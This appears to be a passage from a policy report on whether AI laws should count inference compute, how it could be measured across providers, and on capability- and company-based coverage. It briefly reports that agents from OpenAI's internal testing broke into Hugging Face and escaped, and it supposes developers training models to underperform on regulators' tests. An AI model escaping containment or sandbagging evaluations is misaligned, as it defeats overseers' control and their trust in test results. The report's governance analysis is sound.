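The cost of inference limits how many companies would avoid the thresholds in current laws by using less compute for training and more for inference. Suppose a developer expects to use 10^25 operations on training a model and another 10^25 on serving customers. Epoch AI's analysis of compute allocation assumes, for simplicity, that a tenfold cut in training compute requires ten times more inference compute for the same results. Under that assumption, the developer could train with 10^24 operations and stay well below the European threshold, but serving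 customers would take 10^26, making its total compute about five times as large. Pistillo and Villalobos likewise expect that avoiding a threshold this way could be uneconomical.

The cost of using a lot of inference compute per task doesn't deter someone with only a few important tasks. A good definition would therefore focus on this intensive use, which adds little to any total of inference compute.

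### Knowing in advance who is covered

A developer can work out before training whether a training-compute trigger will apply, and California's annual review asks for such early notice where possible.

Ord's main objection to adding inference compute to the threshold is that the law would then regulate dangerous uses rather than dangerous objects. Under existing thresholds, a model is either above the line or below it. If inference counted, the same model could be above the line for one customer and below it for another.

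This objection applies fully to the rule from Pistillo and Villalobos and to the weighted sum, because neither has a value for inference compute before training. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that training compute is already hard to measure. They warn that uncertainty could lead some developers to break a rule unknowingly and others to avoid work that the rule allows. Their formula would add to that uncertainty unless the law specified the inference budget to use.

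A developer could commit to a maximum inference budget in advance. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the longest reasoning their service allows on a single call and test for dangerous capabilities at that length. The proposal doesn't count the declared budget toward a threshold, but a law could do so. The developer of the 10^24 model would then know before training that a limit of 500,000 tokens would put the model at about 10^26.

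But a declared limit is easy to get around. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the example model would count as about 5 × 10^24 at Ord's weight and stay below the European threshold, yet its customers could still send a hundred requests about the same problem. If the developer raised the limit after release, the law would start to apply to the model too late for any precautions during training.

Ord's second threshold does much better on this test, because a developer knows roughly how much pretraining it plans and whether it intends to teach the model to reason at length. The law would still need to define training for long reasoning, since developers also use reinforcement learning to make models polite or safe. Any definition based on the amount of compute would need a very low cutoff.

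The remaining difficulty is that someone else can add reasoning training later. If a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 10^24 operations and no reasoning training, another company could add it for perhaps 1% of the original compute, or 10^22 operations. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, that would cost about $7,000. The model would then meet both conditions, but the original developer would have had no reason to expect it. The law would have to specify who takes on the duties, which SB 53 leaves open for companies that fine-tune open-weight models.

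Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lowering the threshold tenfold for models that learn from a larger teacher model. That adjustment is much easier to apply in advance, because the developer chooses the teacher before training the student.

### Budgets that users choose

Developers control only part of the inference their models use, and none of the inference other people run once the weights are public. If a rule counted the inference people actually use, DeepSeek could become subject to legal duties for a model because someone outside the company ran it for a very long time.

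The law could instead assign the duties to whoever runs the compute-heavy task. This would tie responsibility to use, but it would apply to hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses that have never trained a model. Someone would also have to monitor how much compute each user uses.

Another option is to assume the largest amount of inference compute that anyone could usefully apply. The developer's duties would then no longer depend on how its customers use the model. But every model with the same training compute would get the same adjustment, so the rule would amount to a lower training-compute threshold.

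On Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, the European threshold would fall from 10^25 to 10^23 for most tasks, and to between 10^21 and 10^22 for maths and coding. Since almost every general-purpose model can write code, the lower range would apply to nearly all of them, including models that a student could afford to train. Pistillo and Villalobos note that there were already hundreds of models above 10^23, and even more above 10^22, too many for regulators to monitor easily.

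Ord's second threshold avoids most of this because it depends on whether a model can use a large amount of inference compute, regardless of how much a particular user runs. But it treats a model that people use only for short answers the same as one that runs for days.

### Techniques that improve after the law is written

An exchange rate between training and inference compute would soon be outdated if written into law. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Under a rule that counts inference, the newer model would appear to need less regulatory attention on these problems, although it performs just as well and costs about a third as much to run.

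Other improvements let models benefit from larger token budgets. MIRI found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so a regulator couldn't safely use current tests to fix the maximum useful budget. A plateau in those tests can also be misleading because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, it may result from a time limit or a cap on the number of steps.

Better scaffolds cause a different error, since they can improve results without using more compute. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4 in PI than in DeepSeek Harness, at less than a quarter of the cost. A formula that counts operations would probably rate the model as more capable in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower.

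Ord's second threshold needs no new calculation each time someone improves a scaffold or sampling method. But the gap between 10^24 and 10^26 implies that heavy inference is worth about 100 times the training compute, and better techniques could raise that multiple. Better training algorithms would also make models below 10^24 more capable, which is a problem for any fixed threshold. Still, an agency would have only one number to revise, whereas the other two designs would need new exchange rates for each kind of task.

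## Measuring inference compute in deployed models

If a law counted the inference compute used on each task, someone would have to measure it. Companies that serve models record a great deal about each request, but an agent may spread one task over several companies and machines, each of which records only part of the work.

### One task, three models

A hypothetical small security firm checks clients' software for flaws, using a scaffold that runs on a rented cloud server. For each job, the scaffold uses company A's model to plan, company B's model to write test code, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which runs on a machine in the firm's office, to read long files. A and B keep the size of their models secret. In this example, A's model uses 2 × 10^11 operations per token and B's uses 10^11.

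One job takes 5 million tokens on A's model, 20 million on B's and 100 million on V4.1-Flash, of which 80 million are input tokens. The total is about 4.9 × 10^18 operations.

| Party | What it can see | Operations it can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | Its own 5 million tokens, and whose account used them | 10^18 |
| Company B | Its own 20 million tokens, and whose account used them | 2 × 10^18 |
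| Cloud provider | The size of the rented server, its running time and its network traffic | None |
| Security firm | All 125 million tokens, and which calls belong to the job | 1.9 × 10^18, for V4.1-Flash only |

No one listed in the table can calculate the total inference compute. The firm has every token count, but it knows the operations per token only for V4.1-Flash, because DeepSeek published the model's design. A and B can convert their own tokens into operations but don't know about each other's calls.

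If the firm had rented AI chips to run V4.1-Flash, the cloud provider would know more. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) report that cloud providers already record the hardware a customer reserves, how long the customer uses it, network traffic and energy use. Some also record how busy each chip is. Providers don't collect the customer's code or data, so they could estimate how many operations a job used but not tell what the job was for.

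The firm sees all the calls only because it runs the scaffold itself. If it published the software for others to download, as the Princeton researchers did with SWE-agent, the record of each run would stay with the user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that scaffolding software often already logs some of an agent's actions, and suggests that logs could also include the compute the agent has used so far.

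### What large providers already record

Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for governing inference, using documentation that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published by May 2026. Six monitor inference, seven verify claims about it, and seven restrict what a model or customer can do. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. "Near-term" mechanisms need two or three years of integration work, those that "require R&D" need perhaps five to ten years, and "speculative" ones exist only as ideas.

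Fifteen of the twenty are currently deployable, two are near-term, two require R&D and one is speculative. These are the ones that matter most for measuring compute:

| Mechanism | What it provides | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | Tokens read and written in each request | Currently deployable |
| Reasoning and cache accounting | Separate counts for reasoning and for reused text | Currently deployable |
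| Region tracking | Where the provider routed a request | Currently deployable |
| Account identity and request tracing | Whose account made each request | Currently deployable |
| Attested inference | Evidence from protected hardware of which model ran | Near-term |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer | Requires R&D |
| Power monitoring | Energy used by each request | Speculative |

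All four providers supply token counts, partly because they charge by the token. They also count reasoning tokens separately, even when customers see only a summary of the reasoning. The separate count for reused text matters just as much for agents, because their scaffolds repeatedly resend the same history. If company B had reused saved calculations for 15 million of the firm's 20 million tokens, counting all 20 million as newly processed would overstate B's compute about fourfold.

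A regulator might not be able to rely on a top-rated mechanism as it stands. Region tracking, for example, shows where a provider sent a request but doesn't prove which chips processed it.

To check Ansari's ratings, a second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms. The second rater agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two, neither of which measures compute. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. Without that credit, kappa is 0.53. Changing a single rating would move the weighted figure by about 0.13, so the check is only weak support for the ratings.

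A regulator would still have to convert tokens into operations, and the EU already has a way to obtain the number of operations per token. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a form on which a developer states how many operations its model uses on a specified job, such as generating 100,000 tokens. For V4-Pro, the figure would be about 10^16. It is meant as a guide to energy use, but dividing it by the number of tokens gives the operations per token, which the security firm lacks.

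The firm could not get the figure from the form, because it is available only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, only on request, and they must keep it confidential. But the firm could report its token counts to a regulator, which could then multiply them by the figure.

Using one compute rate per token for each model would give only a rough estimate. V4.1-Flash, for example, uses twice as much compute to write a token as to read one, so applying the writing rate to all 100 million of the firm's tokens would give 3.2 × 10^18 operations instead of 1.9 × 10^18.

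### Companies that misreport

Ansari's ratings hold mainly when the deployer, the company running the model for others, cooperates. Ansari also judged how well each of the twenty mechanisms would work against deployers with low, medium and high resources. He rated only 11 of the 60 combinations adequate, and nine of those involved deployers with low resources. He rated no mechanism adequate against a state-level deployer, which could run models on its own infrastructure and decide what to report. The second rater did not check these judgements.

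A provider's token records are more reliable for paid requests, because undercounting loses it revenue and overcounting risks complaints from customers who keep their own logs. The provider could still send a regulator different figures from those on its bills, but an auditor could compare the two.

When a company uses its own models, no outside customer can check its count of the inference compute. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal testing, so a law that measured inference compute from customers' bills would have missed what they used.

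Energy use could provide an independent check on reported compute, because every operation takes power. But none of the four providers offers energy figures for individual requests. The EU AI Act requires developers to document energy use, though *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. An estimate calculated from reported compute can't be used to check whether that compute is correct.

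Attested inference would be stronger evidence. A protected part of the hardware signs a statement about the model and software the hardware is running, and an outsider can check the signature. Cloud companies already sell hardware that can do this, but the four providers don't offer attestation through the services customers use to call models. Cryptographic proofs require less trust in the hardware, but they take far too much computation for the largest models.

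Both methods can show that a particular computation took place, but a regulator would also need to know that a company had declared all of its computations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) studies how the operator of a computing cluster could prove to an auditor that it had run no undeclared work. This could make a count for a known data centre more complete, but it would not reveal a machine the auditor didn't know about.

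### Logging compute by purpose

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) contains the most detailed recent plan for internal records. Each AI company would keep a database of all the computing time it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one hour on one AI chip) and divided into four categories: research and development, inference for customers, internal inference, and monitoring.

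An entry for customer inference would record the account, the type of chip, the time, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used in training. It would include the text unless the customer's contract barred the company from keeping it. An entry for internal inference would also identify any AI research jobs the model had launched.

The company would combine these entries into a breakdown, have an outside auditor check it, and then publish it, perhaps every two weeks. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, 64% of computing time goes to research that makes AI more capable and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% both serves customers and supplies training data. Safety filters and other research take 4% each, and the remaining 7% is idle.

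Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the plans that large developers publish under SB 53, then move them to a channel with greater liability as soon as possible.

Such a log could support a legal trigger by recording internal inference, which customer bills leave out, and how much customer inference had fed into training. The European Commission's guidelines don't specifically address customer inference that feeds into training. In the example breakdown, it is about a tenth of all customer inference. If a developer used 4 × 10^25 operations to serve customers, a tenth would be 4 × 10^24. If regulators treated all of that as training compute, it would be 40% of the European training-compute threshold.

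The log is much less useful for measuring a single task. Research entries link to the agents and jobs they started, but customer entries have no such links. Company B's log would show many calls from the security firm's account but not which ones belonged to the same job, and the published percentages would show even less.

GPU-hours measure time, so a regulator would have to convert them into operations. A chip running at 40% of its peak speed does four times as many operations in an hour as the same chip running at 10%, but the log would record one GPU-hour in both cases.

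The plan has these gaps because its purpose is to control how fast companies develop more capable AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an August proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests requiring companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, for example 70% to outside customers and 25% to openly published safety work. Auditors would check these shares, which does not require knowing how much compute went into one customer's task.

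A company would also gain by labelling too much of its work as customer inference under a law that set a minimum share for customers, and too little under a law that counted customer inference toward a threshold. An auditor would have to check for both errors.

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat, but they estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size may be acceptable in a breakdown of a company's compute, but it is far too large to detect individual tasks. For a company that uses 4 × 10^25 operations a year, 6% is 2.4 × 10^24 operations, enough to run about 12,000 network attacks, each using a billion tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters.

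### Work split across accounts and machines

If the law required a report for every task above 3 × 10^18 operations, the security firm's job would need one, but neither A's share nor B's would exceed the threshold. The firm split the work because its scaffold uses a different model for each part of the job, not to avoid the law.

Some customers might split work deliberately. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank transactions to stay below a reporting limit. They conclude that regulators could probably detect it in the training of frontier models. Cloud providers would verify customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body, which could look for jobs that are parts of one larger job.

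This approach relies on features of frontier training that a single inference task lacks. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host such training and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. At full speed, training with 10^25 operations would take 50,000 A100 chips about a week, while the billion-token attack would take one chip about a week. Eight chips, an amount that thousands of ordinary customers rent, could complete the attack in less than three days at a third of their full speed.

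The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that compute suits verification partly because only a few companies have enough of it. That is true of the compute needed for large training runs, but not of the compute needed for a single task.

Cloud marketplaces reduce the problem somewhat. Amazon and Google sell access to models from several developers, so if the security firm bought both A's and B's models through one marketplace, the marketplace's operator could see 25 million tokens, which account for about 61% of the operations in the job. The operator still could not see V4.1-Flash running in the firm's office.

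Open-weight models are the hardest to cover because a person who runs one at home has no provider to count the tokens. Ansari also describes networks that divide a model's work among many machines, possibly in different countries, so each operator holds only a fragment. For these cases, Ansari would use controls on the chips themselves.

### Private queries and trade secrets

A provider can count tokens without storing the text, so it could keep a running total for each account and flag unusually heavy use, even for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their questions. *Visibility into AI Agents* makes a similar distinction between monitoring an agent as it runs and keeping logs of what it did.

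However, account totals are a poor substitute for task totals. If the security firm ran 200 jobs a day, company B would see 4 × 10^20 operations a day from the firm's account, twice as many as the billion-token attack takes. The firm would look more worrying than the attacker, even though each of its jobs was small.

To separate the jobs, B might have to read the requests and judge which concern the same client's software. Privacy is therefore a much bigger obstacle to counting by task than to counting tokens. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance and says it is unclear how much of this monitoring privacy laws would allow.

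Agents could instead attach an identifier to each request, as *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes for other purposes. If the firm's scaffold put the same random number on every call in a job, A and B could report their totals under that number without revealing the text. This would work well for honest firms, but a firm trying to avoid the law could change the number partway through a job.

Disclosing a model's operations per token could also expose trade secrets. Each active parameter accounts for about two operations per token, so competitors could estimate the number of active parameters and, from that, the model's running costs. The EU form limits this risk by keeping the number of operations within government.

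*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way for auditors to check an operator's records without the operator handing over all the contents. The operator stores evidence of what its hardware ran and gives the auditor signed hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. The auditor can later demand a random sample of the evidence. If the operator has altered the sample, it will no longer match the hashes. A secure computer examines the sample and releases only the information both sides agreed to disclose.

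### The cost of reporting

Large providers already count tokens for every paid request, so a duty to keep those records for a fixed period and produce them when asked would add relatively little work. Investigators could use the records to see how much inference a customer had bought, even if they couldn't establish the total used for a task.

Requiring reports on complete tasks would cost more, and much of the burden would fall on businesses like the security firm. Only the firm knows which calls belong together, so it would have to combine records from two companies and its own machine for every job. A minimum reporting level would exempt businesses with small jobs from filing, but they would still need to measure their jobs to know whether they were exempt.

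Environmental rules could eventually reduce the added cost of measuring inference compute. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) reviewed eleven jurisdictions and found that their rules mostly apply to whole facilities and focus on training. It recommends that companies disclose each model's inference consumption. An overview from the G7 French Presidency (2026) lists an engineering standard, IEEE P7100, with methods for separating AI work from other computing on shared equipment. Regulators could use the same measurements to estimate a model's total inference compute, though a model-wide average would not identify a task that used an unusually large amount.

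Ansari sees banking as the closest precedent. Banks check their customers and report suspicious transactions, and regulators adjust the reporting thresholds over time. But that system developed over thirty years in more than 200 jurisdictions and depends on international cooperation to follow money across borders. Without similar cooperation on inference, a customer could move a compute-heavy task to a provider in a country that didn't require a report.

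## Coverage based on tested capability or on the company

A law could base its coverage on tests of what a model can do instead of on a count of operations. It could also cover every company that spends enough on AI, whatever models the company trains. Legislators and researchers have proposed both approaches, and the US government already runs a voluntary review programme based on a capability test, though it keeps the test secret.

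### American proposals for a capability trigger

In August 2026 Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, called on Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, to define frontier models by their capabilities. CAISI would consult companies on the definition and update it regularly. Maldonado objects that compute thresholds can put two models with identical capabilities under different rules, for example because one learned from a larger model.

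The proposal leaves the hard part, the tests, to CAISI. In June the Institute for Security and Technology criticised a federal framework that relied on CAISI in the same way. It pointed out that there is no agreed measure of a model's ability to help with hacking or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The companies whose models are tested would also help develop the tests.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make federal coverage depend on tested capability. According to the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill covers a model, or a system combining models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that pose serious risks to security or public health. A scaffold around a single model might not count as a system combining models. A board based at the federal standards agency would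 design the tests and reassess them periodically. Providers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. King & Spalding thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

The test already in use comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

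The programme soon began to look less voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government still had not published the framework or explained which models it covers.

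### The California ballot measure

A proposed California ballot measure went into much more detail. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, proposed a state commission that would set a "Frontier Capability Threshold". The commission could use exam results, benchmark scores, hours of autonomous operation or technical measures, and it had to consider inference compute as well as training compute. It also had to publish its tests before applying them to any company. Until it had written a definition, a system would have met the threshold in any of three ways:

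- Its training used more than 10^26 operations.
- It passed California's professional exams in at least three of five fields: law, medicine, accounting, engineering and financial analysis.
- It could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention.

The 48-hour test depends heavily on the scaffold and the token budget, but the measure specified neither.

Oldham's measure also addressed improvements that leave the weights unchanged. A covered company would have had to notify the commission of any "capability expansion", which at first included letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human checking in. But the measure covered only companies with "exclusive operational control" of a system, including its weights and training. It would not have covered a company that built a scaffold around someone else's model, however capable the resulting system was.

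Californians never voted on the measure. The state cleared it on 5 February 2026 to start gathering the 546,651 signatures it needed, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. Oldham withdrew it three weeks later. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) had estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies it regulated.

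### A specimen clause

All these proposals would leave most of the test conditions to an agency. A law that fixed them itself might read as follows.

> **Specimen clause (not taken from any bill)**
>
> 1. **Coverage.** This Act covers any AI system that passes the test below. A system is a model together with its scaffold, tools and inference budget.
> 2. **Task set.** The agency draws 60 tasks at random from a larger secret set. Each task is to break into a simulated company network and would take a skilled person about eight hours.
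> 3. **Tools.** The system has a command line and standard security software, but no internet access or human help. The tester uses the agency's published scaffold and any scaffold that the supplier offers with the model. The better result counts.
> 4. **Token budget.** The system makes one attempt at each task and can read and write up to 50 million tokens per attempt.
> 5. **Pass mark.** The system passes if it completes at least 48 of the 60 tasks (80%).
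> 6. **Duties.** Whoever combines a model with a scaffold and supplies or uses the resulting system has the duties in this Act. If the model passes with the agency's scaffold, the model's developer has them too.

Each of these conditions can change the result. A system with a 40% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt would normally fail this test, but with five attempts per task it would complete about 92% of the tasks (1 − 0.6^5). The tasks have to stay secret because a developer could otherwise train a model on them.

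Published results show that the same model can score above or below a pass mark. The first two rows below apply the specimen's pass mark to AISI's estimates, assuming that the agency's tasks resemble AISI's. The other rows apply a 50% pass mark to scores on Terminal-Bench 4, the set of hard command-line tasks.

| Model | Set-up | Result | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models in AISI's hacking tests | 2.5 million tokens | 80% success on tasks of up to about 2 hours | No |
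| The same models | 50 million tokens | 80% success on tasks of up to about 14 hours | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenHands scaffold | 57% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | PI scaffold | 30% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenHands scaffold | 49% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | PI scaffold | 60% | Yes |

If the law named OpenHands as its only scaffold, it would cover Opus 5 but not GPT-6 Astra, and naming PI instead would reverse this. The specimen clause reduces the problem by using more than one scaffold, but the best scaffold for a model may still be one that neither the agency nor the supplier has tried.

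Luck can also decide whether a system passes. A system that could complete 75% of the agency's full set would have about a 23% chance of passing in a single scaffold, because it might draw easier tasks or have a few good runs. A system that could complete 85% would have about an 11% chance of failing. With 600 tasks and the same 80% pass mark, the weaker system's chance of passing would fall below 1%, but the agency would have to write ten times as many tasks.

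### Testing before knowing who is covered

Under the specimen clause, a developer can't know whether the law applies to a model until it has built and tested the model. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model.

A developer could roughly predict a new model's score from its previous model's score. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a model's capabilities are hardest to determine during training, which is when dangerous properties are likely to emerge. Duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft, could therefore start too late.

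Secrecy makes coverage even harder to predict. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* includes the complaint that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers won't know whether the order covers the model they are training if the threshold is classified. De Mooy suggests following the example of export controls, for which the government has long published measurable limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

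Testing every model would also impose costs on developers of harmless ones. In autumn 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warned that such a requirement would be a "death knell" for many start-ups. That now seems exaggerated for hacking tests, since running the 60 tasks once in one scaffold would cost about $600 at AISI's average of about $10 per attempt. Tests that need biologists or laboratory work would cost far more, so the warning is more plausible for biological weapons.

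### Elicitation as a legal standard

A test with weak elicitation understates what a model can do. A developer that tests a systemic-risk model badly may breach its duties under the EU's rules, but under a capability trigger the same test could exempt the developer from any duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore expect that a law triggered by a model's dangerous properties would discourage developers from looking for those properties. They consider this especially harmful because the public currently relies on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks of advanced AI. Their objection applies mainly to laws that let developers run or design their own tests.

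The wording of the law can limit this freedom. The specimen clause fixes the scaffold and the token budget, so a developer can't choose weak ones to get a low score. The developer could still train the model to do badly in the agency's scaffold, and a fixed set-up will understate the capability of newer models as better methods appear.

A law could instead require state-of-the-art elicitation, as the EU's Code of Practice does. But if the test decides coverage, a dispute over what "state-of-the-art" means would determine whether the law applies to a company at all, not just whether a company already required to test has tested well enough.

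Warner's phrase "could be modified to exhibit" goes further, because a model could qualify even if it had never shown the ability in a test. The phrase therefore covers both abilities that weak testing missed and abilities gained through later improvements. But to show that the law didn't cover its model, a developer would have to argue that no realistic scaffold, budget or fine-tuning could make the model dangerous enough to qualify. The board would need to say which modifications count, or the phrase could cover almost any capable model.

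Outside testers would remove much of the incentive to test badly if they were independent and had full access to the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, which do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

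### Tests that age and scaffolds that arrive later

Oldham's ballot measure shows how a fixed capability test can stop working as models improve. Its interim rules treated an improvement of at least 20% on any of four named benchmarks as a capability expansion. A model that scored 85% on a benchmark could never improve that much, because even a perfect score would be only about 18% higher. Once models scored that high on all four benchmarks, no further gain in capability would have met this criterion.

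The commission could have replaced the benchmarks. It would have had to review its definitions every year, and within 90 days if systems showed abilities well beyond what it expected. Companies newly covered by a change would have had 90 days to comply. Other proposals would make updates much slower. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill under which the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

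A test result can become outdated the next day if a third party releases a better scaffold, and updating the task set does not fix this. Periodic retesting limits how long the old result stands. Popular scaffolds change too often for an agency to retest after every release, but it could test a sample. Running the 60 tasks on 20 models in five scaffolds would take 6,000 attempts and cost about $60,000 at AISI's average price, compared with the tens of millions of dollars a year that the California commission would have cost.

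Retesting works best when a company runs the model on its own servers and can add safeguards after a bad result. Developers cannot withdraw a model once they have published its weights, so later test results can only be used to warn people about it. A regulator would therefore need a larger safety margin before release, for example a lower capability limit for open-weight models.

### Compute as a first filter

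Regulators can combine a training compute threshold with capability tests, as Heim and Koessler and Transformer both recommend. They would use training compute only to identify which models a developer must test, and use the test results to determine which restrictions apply.

This solves several problems with a trigger based only on capability. A developer knows before training whether it will have to test, and most small developers avoid the cost of testing. A company above the filter cannot escape its duty to test by testing badly, but it could still escape the restrictions that way, so the law would need standards for eliciting a model's capabilities or an outside tester.

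The filter can also be set lower than a threshold that imposes heavy duties by itself, because a harmless model above the filter only has to be tested. By Pistillo and Villalobos's counts, a filter at 10^24 operations would have covered at most a few dozen organisations at the end of 2024. It would cover DeepSeek's models, as Ord's second threshold would.

But models below the filter would remain untested, and a company that only builds a scaffold would never reach it. Transformer noted in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 weakened the link between training compute and capability. It suggested also covering models with similar capabilities to those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did, and called this "a bit of a fudge". Such a rule can only be applied if someone notices that a model below the threshold has similar capabilities.

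A regulator could fill the gap by designating individual models or systems, as the European Commission can already do for models. De Mooy would combine a public screen with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, incident reports and a power to update the criteria. De Mooy would also extend designation to whole agentic systems and hold accountable whoever assembles and deploys them.

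Designation gives officials a lot of discretion, so De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons, a way out of any restriction and a right of appeal. These protections also matter to developers' customers. De Mooy says the shutdown under the export controls on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, and customers who had built services on the models lost access to them without warning.

### Covering the company

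Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. They compare AI companies to banks. A regulator can assess a medicine as a product because the medicine changes little after it is made, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if something goes wrong elsewhere in the bank. Similarly, an AI model's safety depends on its developer's continuing decisions about security, monitoring and use.

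Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative. A law could instead count only spending on compute, or require both a level of spending and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A company's spending usually changes more slowly than AI technology, and generalist legislators can follow it more easily. But measuring it isn't trivial. The sample definition covers work on models intended to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at a level comparable to typical human thinking, so accountants would have to separate this work from the company's other AI projects. A definition based only on compute spending would be easier to check but would miss other research.

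Company-based coverage works well for capability added by inference compute and scaffolds when a large developer controls them. The developer's duties would be the same whether it improved a product through training, longer reasoning or new tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that runs hundreds of small models in parallel. Together the models might be more dangerous than one large model, but a trigger applied to each model separately could miss the system.

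It also covers internal use. For example, OpenAI's duties during the Hugging Face intrusion would have been the same regardless of how much compute it had used to train the models that escaped. Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion would still have depended on the law's definition of a reportable incident.

Such a law could also work without defining a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find. Between reports, companies would disclose any decision likely to add substantial capability, whether through training, a new scaffold or some other change. This would remove the ambiguity SB 53 leaves about longer reasoning.

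The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to divide the spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one. They also expect evasion to be easy to spot because so few companies develop frontier models.

### Company size with a compute threshold

Recent proposals combine company size with training compute. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has three tiers:

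| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations for one model | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a company to evade the law by splitting itself up. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies are in the top tier, where developers must hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage risk.

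The company tests add duties only for developers that have passed the compute threshold. A company that spent $10 billion on AI but kept every model below 10^26 operations would not fall into any tier. The bill therefore has some of the advantages of company-based regulation but keeps the main weakness of a training-compute trigger.

The bill also lets the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them. It requires the regulator to set them at the level that best captures models and developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking more efficient algorithms into account. As algorithms improve, doing so could require a lower compute threshold, which only Congress could set.

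For developers above the threshold, the bill handles later improvements better than SB 53. The bill's definition of a substantial modification covers changes in how a developer deploys a model, including a new feature that requires a fresh risk assessment. A much larger reasoning budget or a new scaffold from the same developer could qualify even if the weights stayed the same.

Anthropic's proposal for a threshold of 10^25 operations would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

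### Small companies outside the law

A trigger based only on the company misses small developers that train strong models cheaply. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $1 billion would pay for more than 140 training runs of 10^25 operations. A company could therefore train a model as large as V4-Pro and stay far below the threshold, unless it also spent heavily on staff and experiments.

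A spending threshold also misses a small firm that builds a scaffold around someone else's model, because the firm spends too little to qualify. Even a large scaffold company might be outside the law under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which counts spending on developing or training models, because a scaffold is not a model. Legislators could add spending on AI systems, but a threshold low enough to include the small firm would also cover thousands of ordinary software companies.

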